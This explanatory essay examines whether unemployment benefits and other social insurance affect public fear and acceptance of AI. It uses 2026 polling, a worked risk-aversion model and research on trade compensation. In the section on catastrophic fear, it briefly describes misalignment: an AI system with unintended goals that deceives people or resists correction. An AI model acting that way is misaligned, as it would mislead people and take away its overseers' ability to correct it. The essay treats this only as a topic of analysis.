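# Does social insurance change how the public perceives and accepts AI risk?

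## The question and the terms it uses

Social insurance means public schemes that pool the risk of losing income, such as unemployment benefits, sickness pay and pensions. Political scientists have long suspected that these schemes also affect politics. Their compensation hypothesis holds that people accept economic disruption more readily when those who lose from it are compensated. Scholars of trade tested it on what they call embedded liberalism, the post-war bargain in which governments opened markets and protected citizens from the resulting shocks. The same question applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Would people fear AI less, or be more willing to accept it, if they knew that losing a job to it would not cost them most of their income?

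Americans worry about more than job loss. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Similar shares rated each aim "extremely" or "very" important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). That same week, 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

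Governments can insure people against only one of these harms. Insurance works when money can make up for the loss and when only some members of the pool suffer it while the rest keep paying in. Job loss meets both conditions, but human extinction would leave nobody to pay or collect, and a disaster short of extinction could still hit everyone in the pool at once.

Even job loss fits social insurance only up to a point. If AI displaced a large share of workers at once, contributions would fall just as claims rose. Something similar happened on a smaller scale during the pandemic. Average spending on unemployment benefits in the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, rose from 0.7% of GDP in 2019 to 1.5% in 2020, according to its *Social Expenditure (SOCX) Update 2023* (2023). Austria's spending rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Governments can borrow to get through a bad year, but a lasting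 fall in employment would be much harder to manage.

### What counts as social insurance

Strict definitions of social insurance require contributions. The glossary of ESCWA, the United Nations commission for Western Asia, defines it as a contributory form of protection against events such as old age, disability or unemployment. It classes support that requires no contributions as social assistance. The World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025* (2025) uses the same two categories and adds labour market programmes as a third.

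The line between insurance and assistance is blurry for people out of work. According to the OECD, most of its member countries provide both insurance benefits for people who have paid in and safety-net benefits, typically much lower, that require no contributions. Australia and New Zealand have only assistance for unemployment. Under a strict definition they have no unemployment insurance, although an Australian who loses a job does get money from the state. For questions about public attitudes, it makes more sense to count any public scheme that replaces lost income as social insurance.

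That still leaves out several policies that people often lump together with it. Take a translator whose employer wants to replace her with software:

- Employment protection, meaning laws that make dismissal slow or costly, might save her job or at least delay the loss.
- Social insurance lets the dismissal go ahead and pays her part of her old income, usually for a limited time.
- Retraining improves her chances of finding other work but does not in itself replace her salary. Economists group it with job-search help and subsidised hiring as active labour market policy.
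- A basic income pays her the same sum every month whether or not the software arrives, and pays the same to a neighbour whose job is safe.

Countries mix these policies. Danish "flexicurity", for instance, combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and active labour market policy. The distinctions matter for attitudes to AI because employment protection obstructs the change, while insurance allows it and pays for some of the damage, so a person could reasonably want one without wanting the other.

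### Measuring generosity

To compare countries, researchers need a measure of welfare-state generosity, meaning how much protection a country gives. The easiest measure to find is public social spending as a share of GDP. The OECD's *Social spending* reports that in 2024 this share was just over 30% in Austria, Finland and France, and 15% or less in countries including Chile, Ireland and Mexico.

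Social spending is a poor measure of how well a country protects people who lose their jobs. According to the OECD, pensions and health care make up two-thirds of the total, so a country can look generous mainly because its population is old. The gross public figure also does not account for private schemes or the taxes people pay on their benefits. With those included, the United States had the highest social spending of any OECD country in 2021, though the pandemic made that an unusual year. Spending also rises when the economy does badly. Euronews (2025) quoted an expert who listed slow growth and higher unemployment among the pressures on Germany's social budget in 2024, neither of which gave German workers better protection.

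The replacement rate comes closer to the individual. It is the share of previous earnings that a benefit pays, and the OECD usually calculates a net version for whole households:

net replacement rate = net household income while unemployed ÷ net household income while employed

The share of previous income that support replaces depends heavily on the household. The OECD's *Income support for jobseekers* (2023) reports an average of 74% for workers with low previous pay after two months without work, and 49% after three years. For a single person without children who used to earn the average wage, the OECD gives 58% at the start of unemployment and 37% in long-term unemployment. A researcher who picks one of these figures is therefore also choosing whose security to measure.

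Coverage is the share of jobseekers who receive any benefit. Before the pandemic, two out of three jobseekers across the OECD received no unemployment benefit, according to the OECD. Some had been self-employed, some had not paid in for long enough, and others had used up their entitlement. The translator in the example above might well have been among them if she had been a freelancer.

Whether Britain or South Korea has the more generous social insurance depends on the measure. Britain's public social spending is above the OECD average of roughly a fifth of GDP, while Korea's was 15% or less in 2022, according to the OECD's *Social policy*. But Korea has the higher replacement rate for low earners. In January 2020, a low earner who had just lost a job kept more than 80% of net household income in Korea and close to 50% in Britain. However, the OECD found that only around 15% of Korean jobseekers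 reported receiving unemployment benefits in 2019, so the high replacement rate did not apply to most of them. Coverage had improved notably by 2021. A researcher who measured social insurance by spending would predict that the British feel safer about AI than Koreans do, while one who used replacement rates would predict the opposite.

### Two fears

Displacement fear is the fear that AI will take one's own job or many people's jobs. The second worry is much more common. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, reported in TechSpot's *Americans using AI more but fear job losses*, 70% of people worried about AI's effect on job opportunities in general, while 30% of employed people feared that it would make their own job obsolete. Unemployment benefits most directly address the personal worry. The general worry is partly a forecast. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly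 wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades. Better benefits may make that prospect easier to bear, but they give people no reason to expect fewer job losses.

Catastrophic fear is the fear that AI will escape human control or cause mass death or human extinction. Much of the expert concern behind it is about misalignment, in which an AI system ends up with goals its developers did not intend. A capable misaligned system could deceive people or resist correction in pursuit of those goals, and so do great harm that no human wanted.

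Survey questions about catastrophe often cover more than misalignment. A respondent who worries about human survival may be thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, which is misuse and doesn't require misalignment. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Believing, accepting, restricting

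Poll reports tend not to distinguish between believing that a risk is large, accepting the technology, and wanting the government to restrict it, though a person can hold almost any combination of these views.

Acceptance here means willingness to see a technology developed and used. It does not require thinking the technology safe, as anyone who drives on a motorway knows. In June 2026 a Reuters/Ipsos poll, carried in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), found 73% of Americans worried about the increased use of AI and 40% using it regularly. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 13% of Americans were doing both. (Regular use is itself an imperfect sign of acceptance, since some people use AI because their employer insists.)

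The opposite mismatch also occurs, since evidence that a system performs well apparently does not guarantee that people will accept it unsupervised. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people how they would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, and 81% wanted both the AI and a human.

Restriction means policy that slows, taxes or forbids a use of AI, as opposed to compensating the people it harms. People who are very worried about AI do not always want the strictest restrictions. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered Americans four options on the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 43% had that concern but did not choose a halt. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026),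 most people also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet the public preferred slowing development to stopping it.

The distinction between perception and acceptance matters for social insurance because a benefit could make people more willing to have AI in their workplace without changing how dangerous they think it is. A government that tracked only acceptance might then wrongly conclude that the public had come to think AI was safe.

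### The claim in three links

Carried over to AI, the compensation hypothesis becomes a chain:

1. Social insurance lowers insecurity. People with better protection worry less about what AI will do to their livelihood.
2. Lower insecurity raises acceptance. People who worry less about their livelihood are more willing to see AI developed and used, and less keen to restrict it.
3. The effect reaches catastrophic fear, or it stops short of it.

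Any step in this chain can fail. Benefits will do little to reduce insecurity if people do not know about them or doubt that they would qualify, and people who object to AI for reasons unrelated to their income will be little swayed by greater security. CBS News (2026) found in March 2026 that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want the government to restrict it. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the same pattern would appear if a general dislike of AI led some people to give both answers.

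Whether the effect extends to the last item, catastrophic fear, is an open question. If it doesn't, better benefits could calm people about their jobs and leave them just as worried about losing control of AI. That would still have some value, because voters asked to choose between the two worries in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* leaned towards economic disruption. If the effect does extend to catastrophic fear, people would feel safer from losing control of AI without being any safer from it, because an unemployment benefit makes no AI system easier to control.

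### Why comparing countries is not enough

Comparing countries can show whether people in generous welfare states worry less about AI, but it cannot by itself show that the generosity is the cause.

Countries with generous social insurance also differ from others in many other ways. In the OECD's Risks that Matter survey, 53% of Danes want their government to do more for their economic and social security, compared with 90% of Chileans. The OECD thinks the Danish figure probably reflects how much Denmark already provides. This is plausible, but Denmark is also richer than Chile, and Danes trust their institutions and one another more. Any of these differences could make people calmer about their prospects and about new technology. Causation can also run the other way, because a public that already trusts its government may vote for a bigger welfare state. And where researchers measure generosity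 by spending, a recession raises both spending and anxiety, which can make social protection appear to cause fear.

Large samples do not solve this problem. Risks that Matter surveys thousands of people but covers only 27 countries, so researchers can compare only 27 levels of national generosity, and a few unusual countries can skew the result. Stronger evidence comes from following the same country before and after a benefit reform, or from experiments that randomly vary the compensation people expect and then measure their views of the technology.

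## How insurance could change a person's view of a risky technology

### A worker weighs a gamble

Suppose a worker earns 40,000 a year and her employer is about to bring in a new technology. There is an 80% chance that she keeps her job and her pay rises to 50,000, and a 20% chance that she loses the job and lives on a benefit. (These figures are only an illustration. They are not an estimate of what AI will do.)

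Economists usually assume that people are risk-averse, meaning that they would accept a lower average income in return for more certainty. A simple model sets the utility of an income, or its value to the person, equal to its natural logarithm. Changes by the same factor then matter equally, so halving the worker's income would hurt her as much as doubling it would please her. She judges a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Her certainty equivalent is the sure income she would value as much as the gamble. She accepts the technology if this is above 40,000 and refuses if it is below.

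With a benefit of 40% of her old pay, or 16,000, the sums are:

- Average income: 0.8 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 16,000 = 43,200
- Expected utility: 0.8 × ln 50,000 + 0.2 × ln 16,000 = 10.5919
- Certainty equivalent: e^10.5919, or about 39,800

The technology would make her 3,200 richer on average, and she still refuses it.

Now raise the benefit to 80%, or 32,000. Someone has to pay the extra 16,000. If two workers in ten lose their jobs, a levy of 4,000 on each of the eight who keep theirs raises exactly enough. (The cost of the first 16,000 is the same in both cases, so the comparison can ignore it.)

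- Average income: 0.8 × 46,000 + 0.2 × 32,000 = 43,200
- Expected utility: 0.8 × ln 46,000 + 0.2 × ln 32,000 = 10.6638
- Certainty equivalent: e^10.6638, or about 42,800

She now accepts the technology because her income differs less between the good and bad outcomes. Her average income is the same, the technology is no more productive than before, and she is just as likely to lose the job to it.

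### Who changes their mind

A worker who cared only about average income would accept at either benefit level, because the average is 43,200 in both cases. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016), in *Creative Destruction and Subjective Well-Being*, reach a similar result in a model of an economy where innovation destroys some jobs and creates others. At some benefit levels, faster job turnover makes people with logarithmic utility worse off but risk-neutral people better off.

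Insurance can still sway a risk-neutral worker if her own risk is above average. With a 35% chance of losing the job, she can expect 38,100 under the low benefit and 41,100 under the high one, because her safer colleagues subsidise her.

Those colleagues gain less than before. Someone in no danger now has 46,000 instead of 50,000. She still prefers the technology, but her gain over her old 40,000 has shrunk from 10,000 to 6,000. If everyone has logarithmic utility, anyone whose risk is below about 11% would be better off with the lower benefit. Sinn (1996) makes the general point in *Social Insurance, Incentives and Risk Taking* that pooling appeals to everyone before they know how their lives will turn out, but once they know, those at low risk lose from it. For AI, this suggests that broad insurance is easiest to agree on while people are still unsure whose job is exposed.

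In the example, workers accept the technology if their risk is below about 20% under the low benefit, or about 38% under the high benefit. Only workers whose risk falls between those limits should change their answers. A researcher should therefore look for a smaller gap in acceptance between exposed and safe workers where benefits are generous, since a national average could easily hide the effect.

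### An outcome in which nobody can be paid

*Increases in Risk and the Welfare State* (2002), a theoretical paper, distinguishes risks that a welfare state can insure from "background risks" that it cannot. An AI catastrophe belongs with the background risks. If q is the probability that the worker gives it, her view of the technology becomes:

(1 − q) × expected utility of the job gamble + q × utility of the catastrophe

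A better benefit raises the expected utility of the job gamble. It does nothing to q or to the utility of the catastrophe.

Suppose the catastrophe would be as bad for her as living on 400 a year, since zero income has no logarithm. If she puts its probability at 1%, the technology is worth about 38,000 to her with the low benefit and about 40,800 with the high one. The higher benefit moves her from refusing the technology to accepting it, even though she still thinks catastrophe is just as likely and as bad.

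At 2% she refuses even with the high benefit. She would also refuse with perfect job insurance, which would give every worker 43,200 with or without a job. So if people take catastrophe seriously enough, unemployment benefits can do little to increase acceptance, however well designed.

### Do benefits make workers feel safer?

Anderson and Pontusson (2007), in *Workers, worries and welfare states*, tested whether real benefits reassure people. They used a 1997 survey of employed people in 15 OECD countries, so the results are about job loss in general and long predate today's AI. More than half of workers in Spain worried at least somewhat about losing their job, compared with just over a tenth in Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway.

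Anderson and Pontusson's model divides this worry into three parts: how likely people think they are to lose their job, how hard they think it would be to find another, and what they would live on in the meantime. The survey asked about only the first two, so the researchers inferred the third. They compared workers who gave the same answers to those two questions and tested whether those in countries that spent more on benefits per unemployed person worried less. They preferred this spending measure to the replacement rate because it also reflects how many people receive benefits and for how long.

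The effects differed by policy. Workers under stricter dismissal laws felt more secure in their current job but no more hopeful about finding another. With active labour market policy, workers felt more hopeful about finding another job but no more secure in their current one. Workers with more generous unemployment benefits worried less about losing their jobs. Total social spending, a much broader measure, made no detectable difference.

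To show the size of these effects, Anderson and Pontusson estimated what would happen if the United States adopted Swedish policies. On a scale from 1 (no worry) to 4 (a great deal), average American worry would fall from 1.64 to 1.26:

| Swedish policy | Change in American worry |
|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | −0.19 |
| Employment protection | −0.13 |
| Active labour market policy | −0.06 |

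For comparison, Americans who had left school early scored only 0.12 higher than college graduates.

Swedish active labour market programmes would raise Americans' confidence about finding another job by 0.60 on a five-point scale, a large effect, but would reduce their worry only slightly. Worry depended about three times as strongly on whether people expected to lose their current job as on how confident they were of finding another.

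The evidence on benefits is weaker than it looks in the table. The estimated effect of unemployment benefits is less than twice its standard error. It passes the usual test of significance only because Anderson and Pontusson used a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that benefits cannot increase worry. Having an employed spouse, another source of income after a job loss, had no significant effect, contrary to the theory. In 1997, Americans also worried less than Swedes, whose average was 1.81. Anderson and Pontusson think labour market conditions are the most obvious explanation. That is plausible, but it means the reassuring effect of Swedish benefits appears only after statistical adjustment.

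Hipp (2016), in *How policies shape workers' perceptions of job security*, compared 23 OECD countries and concluded that policies that make job loss less harmful seem to reassure workers more than policies that make it less likely. Aghion and colleagues compared American metropolitan areas between 2008 and 2011, which avoids some of the differences between countries. People rated their lives lower where more jobs were disappearing. This association was about a third weaker where the state's unemployment insurance was one standard deviation more generous. The estimate based on individuals was similar in size but narrowly missed conventional statistical significance, and states with generous insurance may differ from others in ways the data did not capture.

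Taken together, these studies make it likely that unemployment benefits reduce insecurity somewhat. None of them asked whether people wanted new technology.

### From feeling safer to accepting the technology

Sinn argues that people with social insurance are more daring, and that structural change would meet more resistance without a safety net for its many losers. The supporting examples come mostly from private insurance. Hamburg's merchant ships, for instance, used to sail with expensive convoy ships to protect them from pirates, until insurance made the convoys unnecessary in the 18th century. Sinn admits that social insurance offers no equally spectacular case. (The convoys are also a warning. Giving up protection in exchange for insurance makes sense when the only thing at stake is cargo.)

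If income protection works as Sinn suggests, people with better benefits should also be less keen on restricting a risky technology. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) presents a model in which citizens choose a mix of compensation and policies that block an economic shock. The two are substitutes, so someone who gets more of one wants less of the other. But compensation covers only economic losses. A citizen who objects to the shock for other reasons, such as dependence on foreign producers, still wants to block it even when compensated. The same would apply to someone who objects to AI because it might escape human control.

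Fear of losing jobs to AI may not matter much for acceptance. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), on attitudes in Latin America, cites research by Schiavo, Businaro and Zancanaro which found that anxiety about being replaced was common but did not strongly predict acceptance of AI. If that holds generally, even a benefit that removed the anxiety would change few people's minds about AI.

Unlike a benefit, retraining should work by making people more confident of finding other work, and it should help most those who can realistically change occupation. In Anderson and Pontusson's data, older workers felt more secure in their current jobs than younger workers but less able to find another. An offer of retraining therefore has more room to raise older workers' confidence, but they may also find it harder to believe.

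Countries with generous protection may also have more workers who are difficult to retrain. Estevez-Abe and colleagues (2001) argue that workers invest in skills specific to one firm or industry only when they have some protection for their job or income. These skills leave them more dependent on particular employers. A country with decades of generous protection may therefore have many workers with a great deal to lose from a technology that makes one skill worthless. Comparing it with a less generous country would then understate how much the benefits themselves reassure people.

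Wage bargaining matters because insurance limits a loss but gives no one a reason to want the technology. If the worker in the example expected no pay rise, she would refuse the gamble under any benefit below her full old salary. With the 40% benefit, a rise to about 50,300 instead of 50,000 would persuade her to accept. Unions that secure a share of the gains could therefore raise acceptance where benefits are low. In a survey, their members would expect higher pay from the technology, even if they worried about their jobs as much as anyone else.

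### What could cancel the effect

The levy in the example leaves safe workers better off with the technology than without it, but a larger levy might not. Even a small levy could make them less enthusiastic, and some evidence from trade suggests that compensation reduces support among people who expect to gain. If this happens with AI, acceptance should fall among well-paid people in little danger and rise among exposed workers. The effect should be clearest in surveys that specify who will pay.

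A new benefit could also frighten people. Anderson and Pontusson, drawing on psychology, treat job insecurity as a result of how people interpret the signals around them. If a government announced a special benefit for workers replaced by AI, it would send such a signal. Suppose the announcement doubled the worker's estimate of her own risk, from 20% to 40%. Even if the levy stayed at 4,000, the gamble would be worth about 39,800 to her, the same as before the benefit went up, so she would refuse it again.

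If people take a new benefit as a warning about AI, they should rate job loss as more likely just after the benefit is announced. A long-standing general scheme should have less of this effect because it gives them no new information about AI. It may also reassure them less, since Anderson and Pontusson suggest that people may come to take old protections for granted. Their data compare countries at one point in time, so we can't tell from them what introducing a benefit would do.

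Money also does not make up for some of what people lose when they are unemployed. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, collects evidence on people who live without paid work. In one Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain was the strongest predictor of well-being, but status, structured time and a sense of shared purpose also mattered. The most telling evidence comes from a German study of people who reached retirement age while unemployed. Their life satisfaction rose markedly, although their income and daily routine had hardly changed. They were now retired instead of unemployed, and retirement carries no stigma.

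Losing a job can harm people even in generous welfare states. One study that Chan and colleagues review found that workers in Denmark who lost their jobs when a plant closed had 79% higher mortality that year. Safety nets still seem to help a good deal. Plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, though different attitudes to work may explain some of that gap.

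In the example, the worker would lose status as well as income. If living on 32,000 without a job felt no better to her than living on about 22,900 with one, she would refuse the technology despite the 80% benefit. Benefits would therefore probably do less to make the technology acceptable to people whose work is central to their identity, and to people in places with a strong norm that adults should have a job. The added loss may be smaller if AI displaces many people at once, since Chan and colleagues report that unemployment hurts less when others nearby are also out of work. However, those who still have jobs may feel worse.

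### How trust could reach catastrophic fear

Unlike these channels, trust in the state might give a person a reason to think that an AI catastrophe has become less likely. Someone who loses a job and receives the promised money on time may conclude that the government is competent and on her side. She may then be readier to believe that it will also stop companies from releasing AI systems they cannot control. That belief would lower her estimate of q, the probability of catastrophe, even though the benefit would not change the actual probability.

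Trust that a government earns by running benefits well could easily fail to carry over to AI. Paying claims on time is weak evidence that a government can judge the safety of an advanced AI system, and people may well see the difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analyses the AIMS survey on AI, found that trust in government, in the industry and in the technology itself were distinct, so respondents do seem to separate some kinds of trust. A benefits office that loses claims or wrongly accuses people of fraud could also reduce trust and make people more afraid of AI.

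Some evidence suggests that trust matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study in which general information about AI ethics had little effect on citizens' trust and policy support, while their existing trust in government or AI was among the stronger predictors. But the study does not show that unemployment benefits create such trust.

Trust in government could also increase support for restricting AI. In the AIMS data, people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, perhaps because they expected it to work. Income protection should reduce support for restrictions without changing people's fear of catastrophe, whereas trust could reduce that fear and increase support for strict rules. Researchers would have to ask separately about job worries, trust in government, the likelihood of catastrophe and support for restriction, because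 asking only whether people feel positive about AI would not distinguish these effects.

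## What trade compensation did to support for open markets

### The post-war bargain

The compensation hypothesis comes from research on trade, which resembles AI in how it distributes gains and losses. Opening a market usually makes a country richer overall, but some people lose their jobs to imports and have good reason to object.

In 1982 the political scientist John Ruggie coined the term "embedded liberalism" for the post-war answer to this problem. Governments wanted open markets again without the instability of the 1930s, so they offered citizens protection in return.

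The bargain included both compensation and the option for governments to put up temporary trade barriers, which gave a struggling industry time to adjust. The AI equivalent would be generous benefits plus some restriction, so we can't tell from the post-war decades whether benefits alone would have been enough.

In 1998 the economist Dani Rodrik found that, across a large sample of countries, those more open to trade had larger governments. This fits Ruggie's account. Rodrik argued that open economies face more risk from abroad, and that people accept this risk only if the state does more to protect them.

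*Adding Another Level* (Schaffer and Spilker, 2016) reviews several objections to Rodrik's theory. One study found no systematic link between trade and economic volatility, which weakens the theory if people want protection from volatility. Another, by Iversen and Cusack, attributed the growth of welfare states to domestic job losses in traditional sectors. That finding also counts against the theory, but it is relevant to AI because technology was one reason those sectors needed fewer workers.

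Researchers had to turn to surveys to find out whether social protection makes voters like trade more. Rodrik's explanation of why governments grew would not show this, even if it were right.

### Do people with more protection like trade more?

*Government Spending and Public Support for Trade in the OECD* (Hays, Ehrlich and Peinhardt, 2005) found that government programmes for people harmed by imports reduce opposition to free trade. Hays later found that the unemployed, the less educated and workers in import-competing industries tended to oppose free trade, and that unemployment programmes reduced their opposition.

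At the national level, social spending and support for free trade are only loosely related. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Support for Globalisation and the Welfare State* compares support for free trade in 2003 with social spending in 22 OECD countries. Sweden spent about 30% of GDP and scored 3.12 for support, against an average of 2.58. The United States spent 15% and scored 2.35. Both countries fit the hypothesis that social spending increases support for open markets, but Poland spent 22% and scored only 2.23, while South Korea spent 5% and scored 2.60.

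Walter (2010), in *Globalization and the Welfare State*, studied individuals in Switzerland and tested each step from economic harm to voting. People who lost from globalisation were more likely to feel economically insecure. Insecure people were more supportive of expanding the welfare state, which in turn made them more likely to vote for the Social Democrats. These results support half of the compensation hypothesis, that losing from globalisation makes people want protection. They don't show whether people who get that protection become happier with globalisation.

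Schaffer and Spilker tested this other half with a survey from spring 2004, which covered the 15 countries that then had the longest membership of the European Union. It asked people whether globalisation was, overall, "a good thing for ME". Of those who answered, 5,260 agreed and 6,780 disagreed, while another 4,176 did not know. Schaffer and Spilker compared the answers with two measures of generosity: the shares of government spending that went on active labour market policy and on unemployment benefits. Six of the countries give an idea of the data:

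| Country | Active labour market policy, % of government spending | Unemployment benefits, % of government spending | Agreed that globalisation was good for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.45 | 5.60 | 61% |
| Sweden | 2.95 | 2.20 | 61% |
| Belgium | 2.30 | 5.98 | 36% |
| France | 2.10 | 3.02 | 24% |
| Britain | 1.05 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Greece | 0.35 | 0.82 | 34% |

Schaffer and Spilker found that people were more positive about globalisation where governments spent more on active labour market policy, after adjusting for individual characteristics and openness to trade. For someone with a 50% chance of calling globalisation good for them, an extra percentage point of government spending on these programmes would go with a rise in that chance to about 56%. The estimate for unemployment benefits was close to zero.

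The result for active labour market policy is fragile. It is statistically significant at the usual level in one version of the main model but narrowly misses in another. France and Britain are also an exception in the table, since France spent twice as large a share on these programmes but the French were less than half as likely as the British to be positive.

Schaffer and Spilker expected the programmes to matter only to people who stood to lose from globalisation. But high earners also liked globalisation more where spending was high, by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for people on lower incomes. Perhaps high earners value a safety net too, or see it as politically necessary to keep markets open. Well-off Danes and Swedes may also like globalisation for reasons unrelated to retraining. When Schaffer and Spilker group people by occupation, they report a gap of about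 57 points, which is hard to believe because their own coefficients imply about 20 at most, even between Greece and Denmark.

They also found that people in more open economies were no more hostile to globalisation, and in some versions of the analysis were more favourable. This is a problem for the hypothesis itself, because if openness doesn't alarm people, it is unclear why they would demand protection in return for it.

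The findings on benefits also seem to conflict with those of Anderson and Pontusson, who found that unemployment benefits reduced workers' worry about losing their jobs while active labour market policy hardly did. Both could be right. Good benefits make a layoff less frightening, but people probably need to expect a decent job afterwards to think globalisation is good for them, and retraining at least offers that prospect. This is consistent with a comparison of 17 OECD countries, where globalisation increased people's support for spending on education but not on unemployment benefits. However, the two conflicting studies covered only 15 countries each, too few to settle the matter.

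### Telling people about compensation

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing countries as different as Denmark and Greece. In *Does Compensating the Losers Increase Support for Trade?*, Ehrlich and Hearn (2014) told half of their American respondents about programmes that compensate people harmed by trade, then asked everyone about trade policy. According to Schaffer and Spilker's account, the information increased support for trade among people on low incomes, whom trade was likely to harm, but reduced it among people on high incomes.

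The two effects would partly cancel out in an average over all respondents. A government that advertised its compensation scheme might win over the people it was worried about, lose some existing supporters, and see little change in the polls.

Likely winners might turn against trade for at least two reasons. They may realise that they will be paying for the programme, like the safe workers in the insurance example. Or they may not have thought much about trade's victims until they heard about a programme to help those victims. If the second reason is right, changing how compensation is funded would not restore their support.

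*Who Supports Compensation?* (Ehrlich, 2010) offers some evidence that self-interest affects support for compensation. Americans who expected to gain from trade were more likely to oppose special unemployment insurance for people who lost jobs to trade, and those who expected to lose were more likely to support it. But these expectations had no influence on support for general unemployment insurance. If the same holds for AI, a benefit reserved for people whom AI displaces would divide expected winners and losers more than an improvement in ordinary unemployment benefits would.

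Politicians who represent the winners from trade seem to view compensation differently from well-paid survey respondents. *Compensating the losers* (Rickard, 2015) examines votes in the US Congress between 1980 and 2004 and finds that pro-trade members with more exporters in their districts were more likely to vote for extra spending on workers who had lost their jobs to trade. Exporters have a lot to lose if voters turn against open markets, so paying for some retraining may seem worth the money. Survey respondents with good salaries have less reason to consider that risk.

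People's beliefs about compensation may affect their support for trade as much as the compensation they receive. Stantcheva found that people who thought other policies could help those hurt by trade did not oppose free trade, even when they were convinced that it would hurt some people. This is consistent with the compensation hypothesis, but the causation could run the other way, because people who already like free trade may find it convenient to believe that its victims can be helped.

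### How Trade Adjustment Assistance works

The United States has the best-studied scheme of this kind. President Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, and for decades it helped people who had lost their jobs because of foreign competition. (The European Union has a similar but separate scheme, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund.)

*Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (Balcazar and Lee, 2025) describes how workers qualified for trade compensation. A group of at least three workers, a union or a state agency had to petition the Department of Labor. One of the department's 20 to 30 investigators then contacted the petitioners, the unions and the firm's customers to establish whether trade had caused the layoffs. If the investigator certified the group, its members could claim compensation.

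According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), the programme's main benefits were funding for training, help with finding work, and income support during training. At times it also offered tax credits for health care and up to two years of wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. The programme therefore combined social insurance with active labour market policy, and workers generally had to retrain to receive income support.

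The programme was small for a country the size of the United States. Between 1996 and 2004 it received 22,287 petitions covering about 2.1 million workers, or some 260,000 a year in a labour force of roughly 140 million. Not all of these workers were certified, and not every certified worker would have claimed benefits.

Trade Adjustment Assistance is now closed to new applicants. A sunset clause in a 2015 law took effect on 1 July 2022, and the U.S. Department of Labor has since been unable to accept new petitions or decide pending ones. As of September 2026, its notice saying so was still in place. Certified workers who lost their jobs by 30 June 2022 may still be able to claim benefits.

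Workers have kept filing petitions even though the law forbids the U.S. Department of Labor to investigate them. By 3 March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from March 2026, would revive the programme. It would let a single worker file a petition on behalf of a group, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

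The United States let its main trade compensation program lapse shortly before generative AI became a political issue. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to offer a similar bargain over AI, because workers have reason to wonder whether the benefits will last as long as the technology.

### Layoffs, aid and votes

Margalit (2011) tested whether the aid had political effects by using the petitions to identify where workers blamed trade for losing their jobs, then matching them with presidential election results in 3,111 counties. Voters punished the president more for local job losses due to foreign competition, particularly offshoring, than for other job losses.

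According to the publisher's summary, *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase with 'off-shoring'* (2011), offshoring reduced George W. Bush's 2004 vote share by between 0.2 and 4 percentage points in the affected counties. This amounted to about 180,000 votes, or one for every 7.1 jobs lost to foreign competition.

Bush lost less support where the government had certified more of the affected workers for assistance, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. But certification was not random, and counties where many petitions succeeded may have differed in other ways. Votes are also an imperfect measure of attitudes to trade, because a worker grateful for the help might vote for the president and still want tariffs.

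Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, come closer to measuring attitudes to trade. They counted demands for protection, such as antidumping duties (extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices). Counties with a history of successful petitions for trade adjustment assistance made fewer demands than other counties facing similar trade shocks. The same was true within the steel industry, a heavy user of such duties. Firms and unions usually make the demands, so the result is better evidence about organised interests than about the general public.

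Chinese imports were a major source of this competition in the 2000s, and Donald Trump campaigned against globalisation in 2016. *Trump and trade* (Ritchie and You, 2021) found that places receiving more trade assistance supported Trump less in both the primaries and the general election, though this result, like Margalit's, is a correlation.

The best causal evidence comes from delays in aid. By law, investigators had 40 days to decide on a petition, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average. Some investigators were consistently slower than others. The department assigned petitions mainly by workload and experience, without regard to where the workers lived, so whether a county got a slow investigator was close to random. Balcazar and Lee used this variation to compare counties and found that delays increased Trump's vote share in 2016.

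The effect was larger where unions were more active, probably because members told one another how their petitions were going. In surveys with more than 200,000 respondents, union members in places with slow investigators trusted the government less and were less supportive of American involvement abroad. Non-members showed no such effect. The results suggest that people judge a promise of compensation partly by how the government keeps it, though Balcazar and Lee did not test whether the benefits themselves win support for trade.

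Together, these studies make it plausible that where assistance arrived promptly, it softened the reaction to imports, but it clearly did not prevent one. Trump won in 2016 and imposed tariffs on China two years later, and Dür, Huber and Mateo (2026) point out in *Compensating the losers* that many Western countries with compensation schemes have seen a backlash against globalisation.

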